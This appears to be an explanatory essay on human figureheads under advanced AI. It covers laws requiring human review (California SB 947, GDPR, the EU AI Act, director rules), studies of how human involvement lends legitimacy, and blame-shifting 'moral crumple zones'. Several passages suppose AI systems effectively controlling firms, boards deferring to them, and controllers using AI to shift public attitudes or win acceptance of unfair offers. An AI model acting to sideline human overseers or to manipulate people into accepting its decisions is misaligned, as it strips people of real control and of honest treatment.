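# Human roles kept by law and human roles kept because they are useful: which would last alongside advanced AI

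## What is a human figurehead, and who keeps one?

A human figurehead is a person who holds an office but has little influence over what happens in its name. Constitutional monarchs are the best-known example. They sign laws that others wrote, and in practice do not refuse. AI could add many more figureheads, mostly in companies and public agencies, because an AI system can take over the work of an office while a human keeps the office. Some would stay because the law requires a human, and others because whoever runs the organisation gains from having them. The two arrangements can look identical from outside, but different events would end them.

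Suppose an AI system reads a company's accounts and contracts, picks the matters that go to the board, drafts the options, recommends one and writes the minutes. A director reads a summary, asks the same system a question or two, and votes for the recommendation. Directors have always relied on papers that other people prepared, so relying on an AI system's papers is weak evidence by itself that the director is a figurehead. A better test is whether any sensible adult in the same position would have cast the same votes. If so, the director has little influence, whatever powers the company's constitution gives the board.

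A human figurehead can keep full power to overrule an AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an imaginary scenario in which corporate boards try to change direction against the advice of their AIs, and the share price plummets because the AIs had a far better strategy. The boards are still free to overrule the AIs, but doing so costs them a fortune, and presumably they learn not to. A large enough gap in competence would produce this result even if the AIs were obedient and the directors were brave.

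So why is the director still there?

### Need, rule or use

The company may still need the director's work. An organisation can need people a great deal even when AI does most of the writing, as at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By October 2026 AI wrote most of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google's own assessment of one of its models, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and automation of some components while humans remain involved. An engineer in that position is not a figurehead, because the work would suffer without them.

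"Steer or contribute" is a broad category, though. As worded, it would include both an engineer who rewrites half of a change and one who redirects an AI agent once. Roughly one change in eight was already made without an engineer doing either. If somebody still had to approve those changes, that person might be a figurehead, because a job's tasks stop needing a person one at a time while its title stays the same.

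The 88% figure also can't be relied on to stay the same. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers a late November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The phrase here means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. That is compatible with the October findings, since AI can help a lot while people remain necessary.

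Now suppose the company doesn't need the director's work at all, but the country's company law requires at least one director who is a natural person. The company then cannot lawfully give that seat to software, even if it wants to. This is *mandated retention*, which means keeping a human in a role because a law, regulation or other binding rule requires it. It relies on an *enforcer*, here meaning any body that makes, interprets or applies the rule, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court, or a state that owns the company. The term is broad because a rule can fail at any of these points. For example, a regulator can quietly stop checking compliance while legislators leave the text unchanged for decades.

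Or the *controller*, meaning whoever in fact directs the organisation, may want the director there. The controller may be the owners, the managers or an AI system. Perhaps lenders like to meet a person, or the company wants somebody to take the blame when a product fails. Keeping a human because the controller gains from it, with no rule requiring it, is *interest-driven retention*. AI systems count as possible controllers because of cases like the boards in the 80,000 Hours scenario. If the directors defer to the system, and the shareholders punish any director who doesn't, it becomes hard to name a human who directs the company.

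### The repeal test

Two questions help distinguish mandated retention from interest-driven retention. If the legislature repealed the rule, would the controller keep the human? If the human stopped being useful to the controller, would anything still keep the human in the role?

| Would the controller keep the human after repeal? | Would a rule keep a human who was no longer useful? | What keeps the human there |
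|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The rule alone (mandated retention) |
| Yes | No | The controller's gain alone (interest-driven retention) |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Habit, if anything |

Asking the controller is a nearly useless way to run this test, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator will say that it values human leadership. The company's behaviour where the rule doesn't apply is much better evidence. If the law demands one human director and the company keeps seven, the rule explains at most one of them, and the other six are there because the company needs their work, gains from their presence, or hasn't got round to removing them. If a multinational has human directors only in the countries that require them, the rule is probably the only reason it has them.

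Liability makes the test harder to apply. Even if no law required a human director, a controller might keep one to bear the legal risk, because courts can fine or jail a human but not software. Under the definitions above, this role isn't mandated, because no rule requires a human to fill it. The test should remove only the requirement for a human and leave every other law in place. Still, the controller's reason for keeping the human comes from liability law, and a change in that law could quickly remove it. The two kinds of retention are therefore less independent than they appear in the table.

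### Dignified and efficient offices

People held offices without doing the work attached to them long before there were computers. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the English journalist Walter Bagehot divided the institutions of government into "dignified" parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. He classed the monarch and the House of Lords as dignified, and the cabinet and the House of Commons as efficient.

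On Bagehot's account, the dignified parts were useful because they won the authority that the efficient parts then used. They supplied what is now called legitimacy, the acceptance by those affected that an authority has the right to decide. A cabinet could get its laws obeyed partly because the laws came from the Crown. Bagehot admitted that the two classes are "not indeed separable with microscopic accuracy", and one institution can do some of both.

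*Hollowing* means that an office drops out of the efficient part, losing its real influence while the office itself remains. This can happen without any official change. At first, a company director sets the strategy and uses AI for research. A few years later, the director chooses among strategies that the AI system wrote, and later still approves the one it recommends. The director's salary, signature and entry in the company register stay the same throughout, and an observer could not identify a particular day when the director became a figurehead.

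Bagehot's scheme only partly applies, because an office that loses its real power doesn't automatically become a dignified one. The Crown could draw on centuries of reverence, but the director of a mid-sized logistics firm has none, and most of the firm's customers couldn't name the person. Where an office has an audience, the controller may well keep the human for the audience's sake, which is interest-driven retention. If nobody pays attention to the office, there is little reason to keep the human except a rule that requires it.

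### Institutions that needed people

The same worry about whole societies is called *gradual disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. Humans steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because a state that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes, or a company that depends on its workers, has to keep those people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. If AI can do the labour and the thinking more cheaply, people lose this implicit influence. Their explicit influence weakens too, since workers who have lost their wages have less to spend and no labour to withhold in a strike. Competition pushes decision-makers at every level to reduce human involvement, and trouble in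 one system can spread to the others. On this argument, humanity ends up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems.

Being needed has limited how badly people were treated, though often not by much. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This is shaky as a general law, because slave economies depended heavily on slaves, whose lives were still intolerable. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They acknowledge that human societies have produced abhorrent outcomes, but argue that even then the system depended on humans, which left people some influence and meant the system would eventually collapse if it failed to meet basic needs.

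No society has yet run without human labour and thought, so we can only infer what would happen in one. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and gives some reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might help people solve the problem. Duvenaud is far more worried, but in the same conversation with Wiblin he conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small share of the wealth forever. The mechanism seems plausible to me within a single firm or ministry, but the prediction about civilisation as a whole is much more speculative.

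*Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "The mechanism seems plausible at the level of a single firm or ministry; the prediction about civilisation as a whole is much more speculative."*

By definition, a figurehead's work no longer needs the human, so the office must rest on an explicit rule or on some need unrelated to the work. Duvenaud extends the idea to everyone. He told Wiblin that humans might end up as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy that they own and don't understand. The repeal test applies there too, because property law would be keeping those owners in place, and Duvenaud doubts that the government of such an economy would go on respecting their claims.

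### What would end the arrangement

Who keeps a figurehead determines what would remove them. A director required by law loses the role when the legislature repeals the rule, a court decides that software can count as a director, the regulator stops checking, or the company moves somewhere with laxer law. The controller can lobby for any of these but cannot lawfully drop the director on its own. Repeals and court rulings also happen in public, so people have a chance to object.

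A controller drops an interest-driven director when the benefit of keeping one no longer outweighs the salary, the delays and the risk that the human interferes and gets something wrong. Nobody has to vote on it. If lenders stop caring whether they meet a person, for example, the company can leave the seat empty at the next annual meeting. On the other hand, no inspector has to enforce the role, because the controller will keep the director in any country, under any government, for as long as the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

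Neither arrangement guarantees that the director decides anything. A law can require a human on the board without giving that person the power to overrule the software, and a controller who wants a human director to reassure people may prefer one who never tries. A director whom the law requires and the controller also finds useful is more secure, because neither repeal nor a loss of usefulness would be enough to remove them. They are less secure if the controller wants a human because of liability law, since a single reform bill could then abolish both the requirement and the controller's reason for wanting one.

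## Which laws now require a human?

Few laws require an organisation to keep humans in charge of it. Most current rules apply to one kind of decision, such as firing a worker or refusing to pay for an operation, and require a person to take some part in it. Company law adds some older and much shorter rules about who can hold certain positions, mainly that a director must be human. Both kinds of rule keep humans in roles, but rules about decisions can require far more human involvement. An insurer that refuses ten thousand claims a year may need a person to take part in each refusal, while a small company may only need to register one human director.

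### From a quick look to a reserved job

Rules that require a person to review, approve or be able to override an automated decision are usually called "human in the loop" rules. Mishal Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts the American versions into four groups. Lawmakers' wording varies a lot ("oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement"), so what the person must do can differ considerably from one law to another.

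**Simple review** is the weakest requirement, since the law requires little more than that a person be involved somewhere. Khan gives the example of Virginia's HB 1642, a 2025 law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement". Kentucky passed a law the same year that makes human review in its public sector depend on the level of risk or the use. Some bills are weaker still, because they excuse a business from disclosing that AI wrote a document if a human has reviewed it. Khan points out that even a cursory review can then be enough to avoid disclosure.

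Health insurers face a stricter kind of simple review. In Georgia, they may not use AI to refuse to cover care unless a licensed healthcare provider reviews and approves the refusal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Washington passed a similar law that requires a physician. Nebraska's LB 77 is looser and only stops insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. A licence requirement limits who can sign and makes each signature more expensive, but it doesn't ensure that the signer really makes the decision.

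**Worker-in-command** rules give the human the power to reject, modify or override the machine. They are easy to find in bills but not in enacted laws. U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025), which two senators introduced that October, is still a bill. An earlier version of California's SB 1011, on gas and electricity networks, would have guaranteed reviewers relevant expertise, enough time and "unimpeded authority" to reject an AI model's output. It would also have banned performance targets that made rejection impractical. The amended text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, appears to drop all of these protections, and the bill's author had it moved to the inactive file ten days after the amendment.

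In health care, California came closest to enacting such a law. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs their care. On the same day Newsom vetoed AB 2575. The enrolled version in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have stopped employers from punishing a care worker solely for overriding the AI or for relying on it. It would also have stopped a company that built or deployed the system from arguing that a nurse's failure to override it broke the chain of liability. California health workers therefore have a legal assurance that they can disagree with the software, but they lack the specific protection AB 2575 offered to those who do, which may matter more in practice.

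New York is a less certain case. The original LOADinG Act, a law on automated decisions by state agencies, defined "meaningful human review" to include authority to "approve, deny, or modify" a recommended decision (New York State Senate, *A. 9430--B*). The newsletter Byte Back reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024 and signed amendments in February 2025. The union federation New York State AFL-CIO (2025) describes the amended law as requiring "continued operational human review", which could cover a reviewer with or without real authority.

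**Independent evaluation** requires the human to investigate, not just react to the software's output. A Washington bill, SB 5956, would stop schools from disciplining pupils based on an algorithm's prediction or score unless a human independently investigated and considered the context. Khan's leading example, California's SB 947 on firing and discipline, has since become law, but in a weaker form than Khan described in August.

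**Reserved functions** are tasks that the law bars AI from doing. The clearest example is in Texas, where SB 815 bars the reviewers who assess claims from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as quoted by the American Medical Association. They may still use software for administration and fraud detection. A bill in Illinois, SB 3702, would reserve a list of nursing tasks, including assessments, care plans and discharge decisions.

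How a law words a reserved function matters more than the function's place at the top of Khan's scale. AB 1979 also belongs in this group, because it forbids clinics to let AI "independently perform" any clinical function that legally requires a licence. But an AI system that drafts a diagnosis for a doctor to approve is arguably not performing the function independently. On that reading, the law requires only simple review. The Texas wording, "wholly or partly", is much harder to get round.

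All four insurance laws concern denials, so an insurer could presumably let software approve claims and use doctors only for denials. The human is there to protect the patient from an unfavorable decision, and legislators have shown less interest in who approves claims.

### SB 947, step by step

From 1 July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) will apply when, for example, a warehouse's staff-scoring software recommends firing a worker for ninety minutes of unexplained idleness. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the signed text.

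The warehouse must first work out how heavily it relies on the software. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire anyone, so the score alone can't trigger a dismissal. Such systems include any process based on AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the process assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people.

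If the warehouse relies "primarily" on the software, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use either the data behind the software's output or other supporting information, such as a manager's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. This choice seriously weakens the requirement, because the reviewer can open the scanner log, find the same ninety-minute gap that the software detected, and call the decision corroborated. The reviewer doesn't have to talk to the shift supervisor, who might know that the scanner was broken.

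A warehouse that doesn't rely "primarily" on the software has no duty to corroborate or to notify. The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so employers have good reason to describe the software as one input among several. Legislators partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof in enforcement proceedings. Once someone shows that a system made the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause is badly drafted. It opens with "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from earlier versions, and a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover firings.

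If the reviewer finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it, the employer cannot use it for the decision. This rule gives the reviewer more power than a bare requirement of "human involvement" would, but the warehouse can still fire the worker if it has other grounds. The act also sets no minimum training, time or seniority for the reviewer.

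The worker learns of the system's role when the employer announces a decision that relied primarily on it. The employer must then give the worker a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also give a human contact and explain the worker's right to a description of their own data. The worker gets no right to appeal to the reviewer or to be heard before the decision.

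Enforcement is fairly light. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. An employer that skipped the review for a hundred firings would risk $50,000 in civil penalties if each firing counted as one violation, which could be less than a reviewer's annual salary. Punitive damages and legal fees could add to this, so the total risk is hard to estimate. A union agreement can waive the act if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management, and some federal defence, space and aviation work is exempt.

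### What changed after the veto

Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, on 13 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The vetoed text (LegiScan, *SB 7*, 2025) differs from the law in several ways.

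| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People it covers | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days' notice to affected workers, and a notice to job applicants | None |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output, and compile and review other relevant information, "if any" | Corroborate the decision from the system's own data or from other information |
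| If the reviewer disagrees | No stated consequence | The employer may not use the output |
| The worker's data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |

Much of SB 947 is weaker than SB 7, and the notices that Newsom disliked are gone. But it strengthens the human reviewer's role where it matters most, by giving the reviewer's disagreement a consequence. Under SB 7, an employer could apparently have collected all the relevant information, heard the reviewer's objections and used the score anyway.

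The reviewer's independence disappeared later, during the passage of SB 947 itself. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office promised "independent verification" (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). In June the reviewer still had to conduct "an independent investigation into the decision" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). By the end of August the senator's office was promising only "verification" (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026), and the signed text uses "corroborate".

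The law California passed, SB 947, requires something between simple review and independent evaluation, so it doesn't fit Khan's description, in which reviewers compile their own evidence about the worker. An employer can comply by investigating thoroughly or by looking again at the same spreadsheet, and the notice to the worker would contain the same statement either way.

### Who may be a director

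Rules about directors are more explicit. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". That is the legal term for a human being, as distinct from companies and other bodies that the law treats as persons, so software cannot sit on a Delaware board.

The British rule is weaker. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the others can be companies. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it can't be a director in its own name, but section 155 doesn't prevent a company that relies on AI for all its decisions from being one of the other directors. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, allowing for exceptions, but ministers had not brought it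 into force ten years later.

Like Delaware law, Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to sit on a company's board. However, the country's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2025 that an AI system had joined its board as a voting member.

The difference between "each" and "at least one" becomes large if AI can do the work. A company with seven directors might want as few humans as the law allows. In Delaware it can't replace six of them with software, but it can shrink the board to one human. In Britain a private company can do the same, or it can keep the larger board and fill six seats with corporate directors. Either way the law requires only one human, so these rules are much better at ensuring that a company has a human director than at preserving the number of them.

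None of this wording requires the human to decide anything, but other parts of company law apply to any director. Sections 173 and 174 of the same act require British directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and a director who signs whatever the software produces may well be in breach. But somebody has to bring a claim, typically the company itself, its shareholders or a liquidator, and they have little reason to do so while the software is making money.

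Delaware law also gives companies a reason to keep humans in roles below the board. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from other persons with relevant expertise. Software is probably not a "person" for this purpose. A cautious director might therefore want a human officer to present the AI system's report, even though no rule requires that officer to be human.

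### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

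Under the contract and consent exceptions, a European bank may be able to refuse a loan by software alone and bring in a human only when the applicant complains. This is much cheaper than Georgia's approach, where a licensed human must approve every AI refusal in advance. If one refused applicant in fifty complains, the bank needs a fiftieth as many reviewers as it would if a human reviewed every refusal.

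The word "solely" creates the same loophole as in California, since a company could add a human who approves everything and argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court's interpretation brings the EU rule close to California's "primarily".

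Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and policing, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

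On paper, Article 14 is close to "worker in command", because the overseer must be able to overrule the system. But it doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision, so one person could oversee a system that makes thousands.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes affecting both articles, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. It would also delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14. These were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but would instead apply no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular system therefore depends on the final timetable.

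### More rules, and more ways out

American states are adding requirements for human involvement, though the number of new AI laws overstates the growth. In health care alone, legislators introduced over 280 AI bills in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law across 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many of these laws deal with chatbots or disclosure and don't require a human to decide anything. States have been slower to settle who is liable when a human and an AI tool make a mistake together. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed by the time it was published.

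Colorado repealed a human-review requirement before it took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have given people a chance to appeal adverse automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, as the legal news site LawFuel recounts in *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement, which still regulates automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

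Federal pressure runs in the same direction. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in the last days of September, while Newsom was considering SB 947, heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions that took effect in February 2026. In most cases, companies may now let software alone make significant decisions, as long as they inform the people affected and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The act improves on the old wording by defining "solely" automated decisions as those without "meaningful human involvement",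 so a token signature shouldn't count. However, ministers can change what counts as meaningful through regulations, without a new act of Parliament.

Utah went furthest in letting AI act without human approval, though on a small scale. In January 2026 its Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, that lets an AI system renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go through. After that, the system can renew drugs in the class without a doctor approving each one, but it refers uncertain cases to a human.

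A Utah state office agreed to waive the state's medical licensing laws for one company so that it could renew prescriptions without a licensed human. A 2024 law allows such experiments. The licensing laws remain in force, so every other company in the state still needs a licensed human to renew a prescription. Unlike a repeal, a waiver needs only an applicant and an agency's approval, and a successful trial gives the next applicant a good argument for another waiver.

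## Why would controllers keep a human without being told to?

Controllers would still keep some humans in office if every rule requiring them were repealed, because a controller can gain from a person who does none of the office's work. The person may make decisions easier to accept, or take the blame for bad ones. Some customers would rather deal with a human, and some banks and courts will deal only with a human. A controller may also want somebody who can stop the AI when it goes wrong. Only the person who stops the AI clearly needs real power, so controllers acting in their own interest could keep many humans in office without putting them in charge.

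### Which roles can a figurehead fill?

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers might put a human into an automated decision. A controller could have most of the same reasons. The paper doesn't rank the corresponding roles by how much authority the human needs, but its descriptions make a rough ranking possible.

| Role | What the human is there for | Could a figurehead do it? |
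|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, and to fit the decision to the case | No |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | To give reasons to the people affected | Yes, if nobody checks that the reasons are the real ones |
| Dignitary | To show respect to the person whose case it is | Disputed |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | Yes |
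| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Yes |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Mostly |
| Warm body | To keep a job | Yes |
| Interface | To link the system to its users | Yes |

A human who corrects a system's mistakes can be worth keeping even if they aren't very good at it. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations a human had reviewed, as Crootof and colleagues recount. The reviewed accusations were still wrong nearly half the time, but an agency that cared about accuracy would have wanted the reviewers. The case for them would disappear once software made fewer mistakes alone than with a person's help.

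Stand-ins are much closer to Bagehot's dignified offices. Crootof and colleagues compare them to "performative royalty" and suspect that many humans in the loop are there to play this role, but they don't give a count.

The warm body role is unusual because it mainly benefits the worker. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American Medical Association, which prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A hospital's owners gain nothing from protecting a radiologist's job for its own sake. They would protect it voluntarily only if the radiologists were also the owners, as in some medical partnerships, or could make trouble for them.

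### Making decisions acceptable

Suppose an AI system chooses forty factory workers for redundancy. Most of them may complain and leave if a manager presents the list as her own decision, but more of them may sue or talk to a newspaper if they learn that software chose them. The factory's controller therefore gains by keeping a human manager whose decision the workers will accept.

Researchers have measured this difference most directly with imaginary courts. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to legal decisions attributed to an AI judge, a human judge, or a human judge working with AI. Participants rated the AI judge significantly less fair, both in its procedure and in its treatment of the parties. They rated a human judge working with AI much like a human judge alone.

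A human judge has to do very little for people to consider an algorithm-assisted decision as fair as a human one, according to Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. They considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. A controller may therefore not need to hide that the review is cursory, at least from people reading about a stranger's case. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate.

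The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier account of the first experiment, also reports that Black participants saw a smaller difference between robot and human courts to begin with. A human presumably adds less legitimacy when the audience already distrusts the people who hold that office.

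People also care about having a human involved when they are the ones being judged. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether applicants got protections such as an appeal. This design, a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a system.

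| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The 27.2 points combine two different arrangements. In one, AI makes suggestions and a human decides on every applicant. In the other, AI screens the applicants and a human then decides among those who pass, so an applicant the AI wrongly rejects never reaches the human. Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only 3 points. An employer could therefore get nearly all of the benefit with a human who never sees the applications the AI rejects.

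Applicants made these choices in a survey, where human review cost nothing and took no time, so the figures probably overstate what a human is worth to a real employer. But in both the survey and the court experiments, having a human involved mattered a lot, and how deeply they were involved mattered much less.

The controller would lose this benefit if a scandal made people stop trusting the human's signature, or if people came to accept AI decisions without one. A scandal might do more damage than the experiments suggest, because a newspaper story about a cursory review usually includes someone the review harmed.

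### Could a machine win more acceptance than a person?

AI has overtaken people at many skills, so why couldn't it become better than people at legitimacy?

The best reply is that legitimacy is a status that skill alone can't produce. A judge can send somebody to prison because she holds an office under the constitution. A stranger in the public gallery or a machine can't, even if cleverer than the judge. However, people give judges and politicians their status, and they could give it to software too. Voters could also knowingly elect a figurehead who promises to do whatever the software recommends.

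AI can provide some of what people want from a decision-maker. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) analysed 921 responses to hiring scenarios and found that explanations made both the process and the outcome seem fairer. AI can write a detailed explanation for every rejected applicant, which few human recruiters have time to do. In a survey experiment on criminal courts, *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, respondents found an AI judge more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of the people involved. Human judges are known to be inconsistent, so a machine could already have an advantage in consistency.

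AI can also help people accept a decision they dislike. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced a decision that went against their stated preference, and those who used the display saw the decision as more legitimate. But the display worked by showing participants what other humans had lived through, so the result is weak evidence that they would accept a machine as the authority.

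The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes research in which people accepted unfair offers more readily from AI than from another person. One of the researchers speculates that this is because we expect reciprocity and emotional fairness from humans. If so, a human can be a liability when the controller wants people to accept a bad deal, because the same low pay offer may be more insulting from a manager than from software.

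The human's advantage could also shrink if people come to think less of humans. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, comparing humans with AI makes people more aware of human bias, which could make them more open to AI in some contexts.

However, public acceptance of AI does not always grow as people get used to it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that acceptance had fallen. Trust may also be the wrong measure. In the *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) experiment, telling people about the benefits of AI for routine government tasks modestly raised their trust in government (a regression coefficient of 0.36) but reduced their sense of control. When the researchers emphasised the risks of delegating to AI, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted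 less delegation.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that better AI won't necessarily make the human redundant. If applicants wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes, the human's advantage should have been larger when the system made more of them. Instead, it was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it rejected 30%. People seem to want a human partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as respect. But a system that wrongly rejects even 10% of qualified applicants is bad, and the experiment can't show how people would feel about one that almost never does.

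The claim that legitimacy will always need a human therefore looks too strong. Humans have an advantage now because of people's attitudes, but these vary between groups and tasks, and a controller with good AI would have the means and motive to change them. Controllers will probably remove humans from routine decisions first. Humans should keep their roles in criminal courts and elected offices much longer, because people care about who has the right to make those decisions as well as who makes them best.

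### Taking the blame

A human can also be useful to a controller by taking the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator had little control over the system, but blaming them protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

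One of Elish's cases is the Uber crash of March 2018, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he didn't rule out charging the driver. Prosecutors later decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

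The driver had a brake pedal and should have been watching the road. But Elish cites decades of research showing that people's attention drifts when automation does most of the work, and that they are bad at taking over suddenly. Uber had given her a job that humans do badly, and her failure drew attention away from the people who had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking.

A controller can gain a lot from having a human to blame for a failure, because the organisation can then keep the system. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew lost track of which station was steering because of a confusing touchscreen. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

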